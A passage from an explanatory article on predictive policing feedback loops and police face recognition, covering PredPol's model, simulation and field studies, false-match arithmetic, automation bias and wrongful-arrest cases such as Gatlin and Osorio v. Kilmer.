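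Effects that persist in users' choices might explain a null result when an algorithm is turned off, but not why turning it on leaves partisanship unchanged. The X experiment supports the narrower claim that a feed can shift users' opinions on current issues, such as a war or a prosecution, within weeks without changing their partisanship. Such opinions may be easier to move than party loyalty, and the Meta team measured a different set of attitudes in a different year.

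Small average effects could still matter in a close election or on a site with tens of millions of users. They could also grow if an operator changed everyone's feed at once. In all of these trials, participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds, and the politicians, journalists and entertainers who post for large audiences had no reason to change what they wrote. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation by more than their trial did, because creators would adapt to the new ranking. But creators might instead learn to write hostile posts that the new ranking scores as constructive. Testing this would require an operator to change the feeds of everyone in whole regions, including the people who write the posts.

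## Predictive policing and the data it produces

A recommender can learn how people respond only to the posts it shows them. Crime prediction software has a similar limit because police mostly notice crimes where they patrol. If the software sends officers to a street and then learns from what they record there, it may help produce the evidence for its own predictions, much as a feed can create demand for a topic. The strength of this effect depends on how the software uses past crimes and how the police learned of them.

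### How one crime raises the predicted rate

The American company PredPol sold software that predicts where crime will happen, and its founders helped publish the method. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) describe the version they tested in Los Angeles and Kent, England, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. They borrowed the idea from earthquake research. Just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, a burglary seems to make further burglaries more likely in the same place for a while.

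The model divides a city into boxes 150 metres square and predicts a crime rate for each:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the predicted rate in box n at time t, and μₙ is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of records. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime immediately adds θω to the rate, and this addition fades at a speed set by ω. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off. If θ is below 1, each chain of aftershocks eventually dies out.

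Suppose, using invented numbers, that a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or about seven a year, with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. A burglary today adds 0.02 to the predicted rate, doubling it. The addition falls to about 0.01 after a week and 0.001 after a month. The burglary also counts for a year towards the estimate of the background rate.

In the trials, the software ranked the boxes every morning and put the top 20 for each shift on a map. The list changed slowly. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the boxes on a given day appeared again the next day, and about three-quarters were still there after fifteen days.

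PredPol's model uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The company's founders called the model race-neutral because it uses no information about individuals. But it can learn only from crimes the police recorded, and they record some kinds of crime in some places much more completely than others.

### Discovered and reported incidents

Discovered incidents are crimes that police record because officers were present, for example when they find drugs on someone they have stopped. Reported incidents are crimes that police record because a member of the public told them. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sends officers.

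The public reports most recorded crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) says around 80% of reports come from victims and witnesses and 6% from police at the scene, with the rest from sources such as alarms. The balance varies by type of crime, because a burglary victim has good reasons to call the police and the buyer and seller in a drug deal do not.

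In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated the use of PredPol for drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared police records with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use varied little across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

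Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The software was only repeating a pattern already in the records, so this result does not require a feedback loop.

To study feedback, they assumed that officers would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data for later predictions. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. The simulation shows what would follow if extra patrols find extra crime, but the 20% figure was an assumption, not a measurement.

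The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, notes that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had supplied to police. Critics also objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, that people do not always take drugs at home, and that the company used crime reports rather than arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the Oakland data included incidents without an arrest, and that about 65% of them concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near a person's home. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison.

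*Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites emails in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes the software could predict. The emails are evidence that the company was willing to sell drug-crime forecasts, but not that any police department bought them. The Oakland results are therefore a fair warning about drug enforcement, but a poor guide to software that predicts burglaries from victims' reports.

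### Where the feedback loop ends

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a simpler model to work out where such a process leads. A single officer covers two areas, called North and South here. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area that matches its colour. If she discovers a crime there, she adds a ball of the same colour.

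Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Every long-run split of patrols is then equally likely, from nearly all in North to nearly all in South. The split depends on chance in the early draws, and no one can tell from the records that the crime rates are equal.

If the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to North and an 11% chance in South, the model eventually sends every patrol to South. When she divides her time evenly, South produces 11 new records for every 10 from North. The model uses those records to send her to South slightly more often, which widens the gap in the next records. North still has nearly as much crime as South, but she no longer patrols there and so doesn't record it.

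This shift can take a very long time. If both colours grew at exactly their expected rates from one ball each, the urn would contain more than 30 billion balls before North's share fell to 10%. Chance can shift the shares much sooner, and so can discarding old records, which would otherwise outweigh new ones. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round, roughly as PredPol discards old data. They used Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use to compare the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime. The area with the most should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

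Most real systems also use reported incidents, which arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Let d be the rate at which she discovers crimes in an area she visits, and r the rate at which its residents report them, with subscripts N and S for the two areas. The weights w_d and w_r, which add up to 1, set how much each kind of incident counts. Patrols settle at the point where North's share of new records equals its share of patrols. If South has the higher discovery rate, North's limiting share is:

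x = ν − √(ν² − w_r r_N / [w_d(d_S − d_N)])

where ν = ½ + w_r(r_N + r_S) / [2w_d(d_S − d_N)]

Suppose the rates are 10% in North and 20% in South for both kinds of incident. North has a third of the crime, so by the standard that Ensign and colleagues use, it should receive a third of the patrols. With equal weights, ν = 2 and x = 2 − √3, or about 27%. The error grows with the weight on discovered incidents:

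| Weight on discovered incidents | North's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 26.8% |
| 0.9 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 0% |

As Ensign and colleagues stress, reported incidents reduce the distortion without removing it, but at a weight of 0.1 the remaining error is less than one percentage point. The model therefore gives much more reason to worry about drug possession than about burglary.

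### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered incidents, with a larger share discarded in the places where police go most. Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate, but the officer has spent 900 of the past 1,000 days in South. She will have discovered about 90 crimes there and 10 in North. If the department drops 90% of the records from South and 10% of those from North, it keeps nine from each, and the records again reflect the equal crime rates.

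A department could do this without changing the prediction software, because the correction applies only to the data going in. The drawback is that it discards 82 of the 100 records in this example. The department could instead keep every record and give each one less weight the more often police visit the area. If the data also include reports, the correction keeps them and gives full weight to those from the area the officer did not visit.

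The corrected urn settled on the right shares in simulations. Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's own algorithm for a simulated year, 300 times. Without the correction, the split of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle on the right shares. The correction kept the split around the right shares, though it remained noisy.

All of this rests on the generous assumptions that officers discover crime at its true rate, that residents report it at its true rate whatever the police do, and that patrols do not deter anyone. It also assumes that the officer chooses areas at random in proportion to past records. PredPol is more restrictive, since it maps only the 20 top-ranked boxes and leaves out the 21st.

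The model also assumes that patrols should match each area's share of crime. An officer who only wanted to find as many crimes as possible should go to South every day, even if the rates were 10% in North and 11% in South. But the resulting records would not be evidence that North had no crime, and going only to South would be wrong if the department owed residents of both areas some protection.

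### Field evidence from Los Angeles and Plainfield

The Los Angeles trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the algorithm separately marked boxes on a map for officers to patrol when they had time, and a random draw decided which map the officers received. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report.

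*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the trial to compare arrests on days when the algorithm chose the boxes with arrests on days when it did not. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the answer, but the days were assigned at random, which limits how far that interest could affect the result. Total arrests in the three divisions were similar on both kinds of day, but arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled when the algorithm chose them. These figures combine the three divisions and adjust for an unequal number of days in one of them.

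| Arrests inside the boxes | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| White people | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 326 |

Black people accounted for 49% of these arrests in the analyst's boxes and 56% in the algorithm's. After allowing for differences between divisions, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant link between ethnicity and whether the analyst or the algorithm had chosen the boxes. With so few arrests, however, their test could have missed a moderate difference. Recorded crime was also about twice as high in the algorithm's boxes, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

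The comparison shows little sign that the algorithm made arrests more biased than the analysts' choices did. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show that either was fair, because both may have reflected the same biased policing. It is also a weak test of feedback, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within each division, and both the algorithm and the analysts could later use whatever officers recorded on either kind of day. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, add that the arrest study did not examine where patrols become concentrated after long use.

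Patrols may also prevent crime, which would work against the feedback loop. In one division, 4.7% of the target crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes on days when officers did not receive them, and 3.9% on days when they did. If patrols had mainly added new records, the second figure should have been higher. But these percentages represent only 46 and 38 crimes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across the three divisions, Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols using the algorithm's boxes reduced crime by 7.4%. The later paper reports a 3.5% reduction for the analysts' boxes and states that the trial was too imprecise to establish a difference between the two.

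Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to reported property crimes, and say there may be reason for pessimism if a department predicts arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. Lum and Isaac take a similar view on this point. The two studies seem to conflict mainly because Brantingham and colleagues studied burglary and car crime, while Lum and Isaac studied drug crime.

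A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the predictions. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the police bought PredPol's software and supplied it with crime records but hardly used it. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) found that officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes at the predicted times, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. The influence ran only from police work to the predictions, so the two were not coupled.

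This made Plainfield a good place to measure accuracy, since patrols could hardly have prevented the predicted crimes. The Markup checked 23,631 predictions from 2018, leaving out the boxes that officers visited. Only 0.6% of the robbery and aggravated assault predictions and 0.1% of the burglary predictions matched a reported crime.

These rates sound worse than they are because the software made 80 predictions a day in a city with about one reported crime a day of the kinds it was predicting, so nearly all of the predictions had to be wrong. It anticipated 34 of 336 such crimes, or 10%, which is a more informative figure. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and pointed out that officers already know where crime tends to happen. In Elgin, Illinois, which stopped using the software, the police chief wrote that many officers thought they could make similar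 predictions themselves.

Plainfield may not have been unusual. In 11 departments that shared their arrest data with The Markup, arrest rates in the areas the software covered were the same whether or not it had predicted a crime there that day. This gives no sign that predictions drove enforcement, though officers may have patrolled without making arrests.

### When victims report unequally

Using only reported incidents removes the direct feedback from patrols, but it makes the predictions depend on who calls the police. If North and South both have a crime rate of 20% but residents of North report half as often, software that uses only reports sends North a third of the patrols when it should receive half. Adding discovered incidents to the urn model does not correct this. The officer finds crime on the same share of patrols in both places, so her discoveries match the existing split of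 patrols and North's share stays at a third.

Semsar and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used data on Bogotá, Colombia, to test how uneven crime reporting affects predictions. They simulated crimes across the city, then removed some according to each district's rates of victimisation and reporting. Two prediction methods both placed too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crime. The simulation did not include patrols, so feedback from patrols could not have caused the error. The likely harm here is too little protection, whereas in Oakland it was too much police attention.

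The direction of reporting bias varies. Isaac cites a study of American surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were much less likely to report crimes. The Markup cites a 2019 federal report in which white victims were less likely to report crimes than Black or Hispanic victims. A department therefore cannot assume that national figures from one period describe its own neighbourhoods.

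Whether people report crime also depends on the police. Isaac cites research on 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. Another study estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. More patrols might therefore bring in more reports, or fewer if residents lose trust in the police. Either effect would create a slower feedback loop that the correction by Ensign and colleagues does not address. They warn that the correction may fail when reports do not follow the true crime rate.

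Such gaps are hard to detect from police records alone. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes grouping areas with similar crime patterns and looking for those whose reporting differs from the rest of their group. An auditor could use this method to decide where to look, but not to measure how much crime is missing from the records. That requires information from outside the police, such as a survey of residents about whether they have been victims of crime.

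### Feedback when crime patterns change

The urn model keeps crime rates fixed, but in a real city they vary by season and type of crime. Semsar and colleagues therefore used crime records from Baltimore, which adopted predictive policing around 2018, to simulate 300 days of patrols starting in January 2019. They compared PredPol with two versions of an older method that maps the density of past crimes, one using a month of data and the other a year. They ran each method in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether the software received reported crimes as well as those that officers had detected.

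PredPol detected the largest average share of crime in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest average gap between the police presence in Black and white neighbourhoods. But police were distributed less equally across individual neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings with PredPol, compared with six with the one-month density map and three with the one-year map. PredPol therefore started out better but tended to deteriorate faster. The older maps were also subject to feedback, so returning to them would not solve the problem.

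The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

The amplification also varied. Sometimes the racial gap narrowed because patrols had begun in one group of neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other. If they kept moving, the gap would close and then reopen in the opposite direction. Reported crimes could also draw officers to a new area, which reduced the imbalance until patrols became concentrated there. In terms of the urn model, the point at which patrols settle keeps moving, so a brief evaluation could cover only a period when the bias was temporarily falling.

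Semsar and colleagues' detection model may also have slowed the loop. Each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting any given crime, so two officers together have a 75% chance and five have a 97% chance. Beyond that, extra officers add almost no new records. In the urn model, by contrast, each extra visit to an area is as likely to add a record as the last.

The Baltimore study has other limits. It treats the police database as a complete list of crimes, so any bias already in the database counts as real crime. It assumes that residents everywhere report 40% of these crimes, which excludes the unequal reporting that mattered in Bogotá. It also leaves out deterrence. The results are better evidence of how the three methods behave than of which Baltimore neighbourhoods have too many police.

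### Systems in use in 2026

PredPol no longer exists as a separate product. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and The Markup reported in October 2023 that it would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, which makes a gunshot detection system, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own similar product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code for Geolitica's prediction model, so the results from Los Angeles and Plainfield may not apply to the replacement.

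Police elsewhere still use place-based prediction. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police, in England, as a deployed example. The risk of feedback in such a model would depend on which records it uses. Victims and hospitals can report stabbings, but police usually learn that someone is carrying a knife only by searching them.

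Other current programmes select people instead of places. US Border Patrol runs units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, according to a 404 Media investigation that Techdirt's *predictive policing* page summarised in September 2026. The units pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If what police find in searches during these stops feeds into later predictions, the programme would resemble the urn with only discovered incidents, because nobody reports what was in the cars that police did not stop.

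## Face recognition and the officer's judgement

Prediction software affects where police look for crime, while a retrospective face recognition search starts after a crime has happened. The search produces only a list of similar faces. People decide whether the culprit is on it and whether they have enough evidence for an arrest.

### From a photograph to an arrest

In late 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis, Missouri. According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), detective Matthew Shute had blurry video of the attack from a camera on a parked bus, but a hood and a surgical mask hid part of one attacker's face. Months later, he submitted a still from the video to a face recognition program.

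A face recognition program converts a face into a template, a list of numbers. A neural network produces the list, and developers train it to give similar lists for two pictures of the same person. The program compares the new template with the stored template for every photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. In St. Louis, the database held more than 250,000 mugshots.

Real templates are much longer, but two numbers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the attacker's template is (0.6, 0.8) and three mugshots have the templates (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A common way to score each match is to multiply the corresponding numbers and add the results. The first mugshot scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, the second 0.80 and the third 0.60. The first therefore goes to the top of the candidate list, even if the attacker's own photograph is not in the database.

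Scores from different face recognition programs are not comparable. Patrick Grother, who evaluates face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 program scored them at 0.41, a strong match on its scale. A 2014 program from another company scored them at 0.56, which was too low to count as a match.

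Shute's search returned several people. The city's policy warned that such results were "nonscientific" and should not be the only basis for a decision. Shute pursued one, Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene. Gatlin was in the database because police had previously arrested him over traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors dropped for lack of evidence. This is also a slow feedback loop, since an arrest can expose someone to every later search even if prosecutors drop the charge.

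The officers should next have looked for corroborating evidence that did not depend on what the suspect looked like. Instead, they showed Feldman six photographs. He had a brain injury from the attack and told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged him to imagine the two men in a stocking cap, and Feldman chose Gatlin.

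Police wrote in the complaint only that Gatlin "has been identified". He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In 2024 a judge watched a recording of the photo lineup and ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

In Cummins's sense of "function", the program's function here was to reduce 250,000 faces to a few. Shute decided which of them to pursue, and under the rules he and other officials were responsible for checking that decision. When police need a warrant, a judge must also find probable cause, roughly a reasonable belief, based on evidence, that the suspect committed the crime. But the judge usually knows only what the police put in their application.

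### Rare errors in large databases

A program can be wrong in very few comparisons and still produce a wrong match in most searches. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it counts as matches. This rate depends on the threshold the operator chooses, which is the lowest score that counts as a match.

Suppose the false match rate is one in a million, the database contains one million faces, and the culprit is not among them. The expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false match is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one is therefore 63%. The same calculation gives very different results for other databases:

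| Faces in the database | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | over 99.99% |

Comparisons are not independent, because some people have more lookalikes than others. If a tenth of culprits had ten lookalikes each in the database and the rest had none, the expected number of false matches per search would still be one, but only a tenth of searches would produce any. Those searches would be especially dangerous, because each would give the police ten plausible suspects.

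In practice, the culprit is sometimes in the database. Suppose he is there in half of all searches of the million faces, and the program always finds him when he is. A hundred searches would then produce about 50 true matches and 100 false ones, so a match would be right only a third of the time.

A match is much stronger evidence if the police already had a suspect. If a fingerprint had led them to one man and they compared only his photograph with the video, the chance of a false match would be one in a million instead of 63%. An officer who finds a suspect by searching a database therefore needs more evidence besides the match than one who uses the same program to check an existing suspect.

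### What NIST's tests measure

NIST runs the best-known tests of face recognition. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for algorithms from the Japanese company NEC, which were among the best. At that rate, about one in 670 searches for someone in the database fails to find them. Developers have continued to improve their algorithms. ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) relays IDEMIA's report that it came first in searches of 12 million people's mugshots and cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40% in about a year.

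A miss rate of 0.15% covers only searches for people who are in the database, so it does not mean that 99.85% of arrests are correct. The test pictures are also usually much better than Shute's. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's main dataset in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* consists of 26.6 million "reasonably well-controlled" portraits, though they also used smaller sets of harder images, such as side views.

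One of NIST's tests, called "investigation", is closer to police work. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* explains that this test has no threshold, so the program returns a fixed number of candidates for every search, whether or not the right person is in the database. A human reviewer is supposed to find the right face or reject them all. NIST measures how often the program puts the right person first, but not how often the reviewer chooses correctly.

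Averages also hide differences between groups. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that NIST's 2019 study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Some were up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Black and Asian people as they were to misidentify white men. In the example with a million faces, a false match rate 100 times as high would raise the expected number of false matches from one to 100. NIST's figures are for software from 2018 and 2019 and may not hold for today's leading programs.

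Even a correct match can lead to a wrongful arrest. In 2024, Miami police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 check. A search correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a surveillance clip from the bank. But the bank had sent the wrong clip, and Vernau had cashed a legitimate $1,500 check the same day. He spent three days in jail. Checking the time of the transaction would probably have prevented this, which no improvement in the software would have done.

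Police may use NIST's results as a standard for buying software. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet permits only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but leaves the percentage blank. This is a sensible way to exclude bad software, but measuring the accuracy of police identifications would require testing officers and software together on real surveillance images. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post that nobody had done this independently.

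### How a machine's answer affects human judgement

People are worse at matching unfamiliar faces than they tend to assume. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), the psychologist David White and colleagues gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better, but specialist examiners were more accurate by 20 percentage points. Practice alone did not seem to help, perhaps because staff rarely find out when they are wrong.

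*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which face examiners for the Australian government reviewed lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners picked the wrong person more often and the right person less often.

Police may use even longer lists. When a Michigan examiner searched for a man who had stolen watches from a Detroit-area shop, the program returned 243 candidates. She chose Robert Williams, who was ninth. In a later deposition she described in detail how well his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched, but he was not the thief. She cannot simply have accepted the program's first answer, since it ranked eight other faces above his. She was convinced by one of the hundreds of faces the program had selected for their similarity.

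Better software can make this problem worse. In a comparison by Clothier and colleagues, described in the same 2026 paper, newer algorithms returned more convincing lookalikes than older ones. Examiners were therefore less likely to choose the right person when he was on the list and less likely to reject everyone when he was not. A better algorithm also puts the right person on the list more often, so the whole system may still improve, but by less than the gain in the algorithm's own test results. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) also links reviewers' success at catching false matches to the choice of algorithm and its security configuration.

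Other experiments change the machine's answer while keeping the faces the same, as the substitution test requires. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some pairs were labelled as already judged the same or different by a computer or a person. The labels moved people's ratings by a full step on the response scale. They changed how much similarity people required before calling a pair a match, but did not make people worse at telling matching pairs from others.

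Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The volunteers in this experiment were influenced just as much by labels from a person, though they said they trusted people less. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a more general readiness to follow an earlier opinion. If so, a second officer's review of the match will not help much if she already knows what the first officer decided.

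People also supervise accurate programs poorly. *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which participants saw the decisions of a simulated program that was right more than 90% of the time. The participants did better than they had without help, but worse than the program would have done alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that most people found easy.

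Ranking also affects judgement. The Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match if the print was near the top of a computer's list. The position was useful evidence, since the right print is usually near the top. But an examiner who relies on it partly repeats the program's judgement, and a court that hears both may count the same evidence twice.

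Combining separate judgements from a person and a program works better. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) finds that the benefit over either one alone is greatest when the two are similarly accurate. But the person must judge the faces before seeing the program's answer, and an officer with a candidate list cannot do that because she sees only faces the program has already selected.

Witnesses face a similar difficulty. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness evidence, told the Post that a program may choose someone so similar to the culprit that many people could not tell them apart. A witness who picks this person from a photo lineup has confirmed only the resemblance. A face search puts the suspect in the lineup because he looks like the culprit, whereas in an ordinary lineup he is there for some other reason, such as owning the getaway car, and it would be a coincidence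 if he also looked like the culprit.

### Arrests without other evidence

The Post's investigation, published in January 2025, is the main evidence on how often American police skip corroboration. Reporters identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Seventeen of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules.

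The finding shows that the practice was not confined to a few places, but it does not show how common such arrests were, because a department counted the same whether it had made one or many. The 23 departments were also not a random sample, because most American police forces keep few records of their searches. Forces with poor records might be more careless than these 23, or might hardly use the technology. Some departments denied arresting people on the basis of AI alone but declined to provide documents.

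The Post counted eight wrongful arrests nationwide after face recognition searches. According to Lazzaro's summary, officers failed to check alibis in six of the cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, and ignored evidence that contradicted the match in two. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. Seven of the eight people arrested were Black. By 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number of such arrests at over a dozen.

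Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* attributes the problems the Post found to police work. This is largely right about the decision to arrest, and entirely right about Vernau. However, the software affects how police work. Without a search, Shute would have had no reason to show Feldman a picture of Gatlin, and the weak identification that followed would not have happened. How officers collect evidence is therefore part of the system, and a department that buys the program needs to change that too.

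### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether an officer may be personally liable for relying on a face recognition match. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

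Osorio's complaint states that under the department's own policy, a match was only a lead and could not establish identity by itself. It alleges that Kilmer relied on the match without adequately verifying who the man was. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and has claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued for damages unless they violated clearly established law.

Judge S. Chad Meredith let the suit proceed. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused Kilmer immunity at this stage. He also saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he had settled on Osorio.

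The ruling does not establish that Kilmer broke the law. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case this early generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and Kilmer can still contest them. Other courts also do not have to follow the decision. Its reasoning still fits the technical facts well. The program only ranks faces by similarity, so an officer who treats its output as a conclusion that someone committed a crime is adding that conclusion themselves.

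The Post's investigation found four cases in which Florence police had arrested people without independent corroboration after a search. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were pending at the time. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, said that officers should be free to "use common sense and available methods". His view has some appeal, because officers have always had to judge whether a suspect looks like the person in a picture. But they used to compare the picture with a few suspects they had other reasons to consider, and a database search gives them the closest lookalikes from hundreds of thousands of people.

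Police are not always liable for a wrongful arrest. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, partly because of a face recognition search. They later admitted that she was the wrong suspect, but a judge dismissed her lawsuit, as White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. Williams, whom the Michigan examiner had picked out, settled with the city for $300,000 and a promise that officers would seek independent evidence before requesting a warrant.

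A pending case in Florida also depends on what the police told a judge. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an algorithm wrongly flagged Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to Torpey's *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (2026), a proposed new version of the complaint also alleges that other face searches had produced contradictory results and that licence plate readers had no record of Dillon's vehicles, but that the police presented neither fact to the judge who signed the warrant.

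If these allegations are true, the judge had no way to notice the problem. A similarity score is not a probability, but a "93% match" sounds like a 93% chance of guilt. Seeing the contradictory searches would have made the difference much clearer to the judge than a general warning about the technology.

### Crimes solved

Police argue that face recognition produces leads when they have no others. A clear picture of an unknown attacker is of little use if nobody recognises him, and officers cannot look through a million mugshots themselves. Police credit the technology with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Federal investigators also used phone location data and social media posts in that inquiry, which led to more than 1,200 convictions. The inquiry illustrates how the technology can work when investigators treat a match as a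 lead, but it does not show how many of the culprits they would have found without it.

The usual alternatives to face recognition are also error-prone. The National Registry of Exonerations lists 986 cases since 1989 in which a witness had identified the wrong person, more than a quarter of its total. A face recognition search could prevent some of these errors if it leads police to fingerprints or location data that they would otherwise have missed, but is more likely to add to them if it leads only to another photo lineup.

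Some statistical evidence supports police use of face recognition. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that the technology was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. However, cities choose when to adopt it and may make other changes to policing at the same time, which could also explain the lower rates. Lower crime rates also don't show that police solved more crimes. A police force could test whether face recognition helps solve crimes by randomly choosing which unsolved cases to search first, then comparing how many of those and of the remaining cases it solved with independent evidence.

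Few wrongful arrests are known compared with the number of searches. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) draws on records of more than 1,000 investigations that used face recognition over four years, from departments in 15 states. Dividing the known wrongful arrests by these investigations would not give an error rate, because the arrests come from the whole country and include only those that somebody discovered. Defendants often never learn that police used face recognition, and an innocent person who accepts a plea bargain may never be counted.

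### Live face recognition

Police in Britain have used live systems in public places. These systems start from a watchlist instead of a picture from a crime scene. If a passer-by's similarity to someone on the list exceeds the threshold, officers nearby receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person.

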